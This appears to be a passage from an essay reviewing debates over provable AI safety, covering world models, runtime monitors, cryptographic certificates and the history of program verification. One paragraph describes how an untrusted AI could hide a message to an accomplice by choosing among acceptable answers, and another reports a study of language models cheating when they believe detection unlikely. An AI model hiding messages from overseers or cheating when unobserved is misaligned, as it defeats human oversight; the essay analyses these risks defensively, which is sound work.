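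This overstates the case against networks. If the 120 tests are random draws from the questions users will ask, passing them all gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.5%, even for a table that nobody understands. Solvers have also proved properties of networks with millions of parameters over infinitely many inputs. The comparison is much stronger against an adversary, who will look for the wrong entries rather than choose questions at random.

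Worden also insists that the world model include the human social world, because much of the harm that AI can do is social. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the demand for symbolic models. Engineers can write down how a robot arm moves, but nobody has written an accurate symbolic model of how people react to advice, flattery or a rumour. Leaving people out keeps the model readable but omits much of the harm. Learning their behaviour from data brings back the opaque component that Worden wanted to remove.

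### Can a proof cover an open world?

Software seems the best case for proof because its behaviour is exact, but even some software requirements are almost impossible to state. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program will never crash an old database server on the internet by triggering an unknown bug. Each message the program sends may be ordinary, and only a particular sequence causes the crash. To state the requirement, the developer would need a description of every system the program might reach, including faults that nobody has found.

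Proving that a program does what its owner wants is a far smaller task, because the program and its specification contain everything relevant. Developers usually try to reduce the larger task to this one. For example, they can prove that the program contacts only three named servers, and then examine those servers. This works well for a payroll system but would defeat the purpose of an AI agent meant to search the whole web.

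An untrusted AI might also hide something harmful in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 timetables are equally acceptable, an AI can send an accomplice a ten-bit message by choosing one of them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so engineers would have to add a rule such as "the cheapest timetable, and the earliest in alphabetical order if several cost the same". Proving that no better timetable exists can be much harder than finding a good one, and Ammann would accept a limit on the hidden information instead. None of this helps if the single correct answer is itself harmful in a way the specification doesn't cover.

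Dietterich's objection concerns systems that have to perceive the world. He distinguishes uncertainty within familiar conditions, which existing methods can measure, from uncertainty about things the system has never encountered. To act cautiously around a kangaroo, a car that has never encountered one must detect that something is unusual. It turns the camera image into a list of learned features and compares them with those of familiar scenes. If the network gives the kangaroo nearly the same features as a roadside bush, no later calculation can recover the difference. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that learned features will separate every unfamiliar thing from the familiar ones, and concludes that safety in an open world can't be proved.

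This is the most serious objection to relying on runtime monitors, because a monitor that looks for novelty is itself a learned component. It applies less to monitors that compare physical measurements with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that the car will slow to 8 metres a second and it is still doing 10, the monitor can detect the error without any concept of ice. Manheim accepts Dietterich's general conclusion but denies that it rules out narrower proofs. Proofs against software exploits, for example, are useful even though they don't stop criminals from tricking employees out of their passwords. Both are right, and they disagree mostly about how much of the danger the narrow proofs leave out.

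Dietterich's alternative is to treat safety as something that people maintain. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineering defines in advance the conditions a system is designed for, and argues that in an open world the design is never finished. In another talk, Dietterich (2025) recommends counting anomalies and near misses, since they can reveal new kinds of failure before anyone gets hurt. The same talk lists budget cuts and staff reductions among the disturbances that push systems towards the edge of safety. Such cuts could leave nobody to check a proof's assumptions, even though the proof itself would remain valid.

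Experience may not correct a faulty world model. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a game in which an AI earns 10 points for acting honestly. If it cheats, it gains 100 points when it isn't caught and loses 100 when it is. Cheating scores higher on average than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, but the AI's model allows only values from 0% to 10%. Its best available estimate is then 10%, however much evidence it sees, so it keeps cheating.

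They tested this with six language models, using prompts to make each one overconfident, pessimistic or in between. The overconfident models cheated almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while the pessimistic ones almost never cheated, even when there was no risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has been told to believe something may just be following instructions. But the mathematics doesn't depend on the experiment, and it also applies to a verifier's world model. If engineers allow too narrow a range for some quantity, more data will push the estimate to the edge of the range and leave it there, so they should treat an estimate that stays at the edge as a warning.

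Even a monitor that catches most dangerous actions may not make the outcome safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks. The survey found that only runtime monitoring had demonstrated use in real products, and its guarantees extend just one or a few steps ahead. None of the approaches the survey covers was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and compatible with a useful agent.

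### Is this the machine in the proof?

Dickson raises another problem, which would remain even with a perfect world model. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof that it refuses unsigned orders. The buyer still has to check whether the machine they received is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor, and a thorough inspection could require taking it apart and consulting the full design documents. A chatbot's user is in a worse position because they see only text from a distant computer.

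Ammann's reply is to link the certificate to the system by cryptography. For software, this could work as follows:

1. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the program and its network weights, and the certificate names that fingerprint.
2. A secure chip in the machine computes the fingerprint of whatever the machine has loaded.
3. The user sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together with a secret key.
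4. The user checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old answer. The certificate should also name the fingerprint of any specification network. If a regulator releases an improved stop-sign detector, the old proof still applies only to the old detector. A system that keeps learning in use would need a new proof after every update, because each update changes its fingerprint.

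This solves much of the problem for software, but the user now has to trust the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect it with sensors that erase the secret key as soon as they detect tampering. That helps against somebody who opens the machine later, but not against a manufacturer who built in a weakness.

Fingerprints are also little use for mechanical parts because, unlike copies of a program, no two sets of brakes are identical, and brakes wear out. The proof therefore has to cover a range of brake performance, and someone has to check periodically that a car's brakes are still within that range. Dickson correctly concludes that proofs about physical systems need continuous inspection, but this doesn't make the proofs worthless. Airlines inspect their aircraft throughout their working lives, and the original engineering is still valuable.

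Dickson doubts that leading AI companies would agree to such access. Ammann suggests *zero-knowledge proofs*, with which a company could show that its weights passed a required check without revealing them. An inspector would still need evidence that those weights were the ones running.

### The older dispute about program proofs

Computer scientists had much of this argument decades ago. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because somebody has written the proof down. Even then they make mistakes. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found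 the flaw.

A proof about a program gets no such treatment because it is long, dull and practically unreadable, so people must either accept it on faith or reject it. De Millo and colleagues also thought that real programs were too complex and changed too often to be verified, and that a verifier would never report success on one.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who replied to the paper at the time, writes in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* that it made excellent observations but offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive supporters. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that the charge of overreach came up again when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics.

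Later systems proved the prediction wrong. The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler are real programs with complete proofs of their main properties, and their users don't have to read those proofs because a small program checks them. De Millo and colleagues had not allowed for people trusting a proof that no one understands.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as people read it, argue about it and use it. This applies much better to specifications than to proofs, because no checker can verify that a definition of "sorted", let alone "harm", is the one people meant. Confidence in a definition has to grow the way confidence in a theorem does. A specification network can't go through most of this process because nobody can read it, so people can only use it and see what goes wrong.

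Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson have revived an argument that the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The designers had not allowed for this, so a proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm.

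Smith argues that every model has to leave things out, but actions take place in the whole world. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by their metal and keep cyclists waiting because a bicycle contains too little of it. Mathematics can show that a program fits a model, but Smith knew of no theory for showing that a model fits the world. The blogger egdaylight quotes a similar, later conclusion from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

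In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer took the argument furthest. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm but cannot guarantee what a running program will do, because a running program is a physical process. That is true, but it applies equally to every use of mathematics in engineering. Hähnle's *Program and Code* sensibly distinguishes a "program", which is a mathematical object with an exact meaning, from "code", which makes signals in a machine. People can verify the program, but they need other evidence that the code behaves like it. The bugs that researchers later found in verified distributed systems support this, since most were in code outside the proofs.

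Some critics still look for a limit on verification in logic itself. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any sound verification system will fail on some cases that contain too much information for it, however much computing power it has. Omohundro replies to such results that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design theirs to be easy to verify. That is a good answer for a compiler or a kernel, but less convincing for a large neural network, whose details come from training.

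Smith also worried about program size. In 1985, researchers could verify programs of a few hundred lines, while the planned American missile defence system was expected to need at least 10 million. AI has largely removed that obstacle, but a longer proof would not have added the moon to the station's model. Learning from radar data might have, since the moon rises often enough to appear in a few weeks of data. Learning would have helped less with an event that happens once in fifty years, and Ladkin (1996) observes in *Limiting Program Verification* that some failures are so subtle that only experience reveals them.

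The officers in 1960 avoided a disaster because they knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which made an attack very unlikely. No radar model contained that fact. Smith was writing about proposed systems that would decide within seconds whether to launch, leaving nobody time to consider where Khrushchev was.
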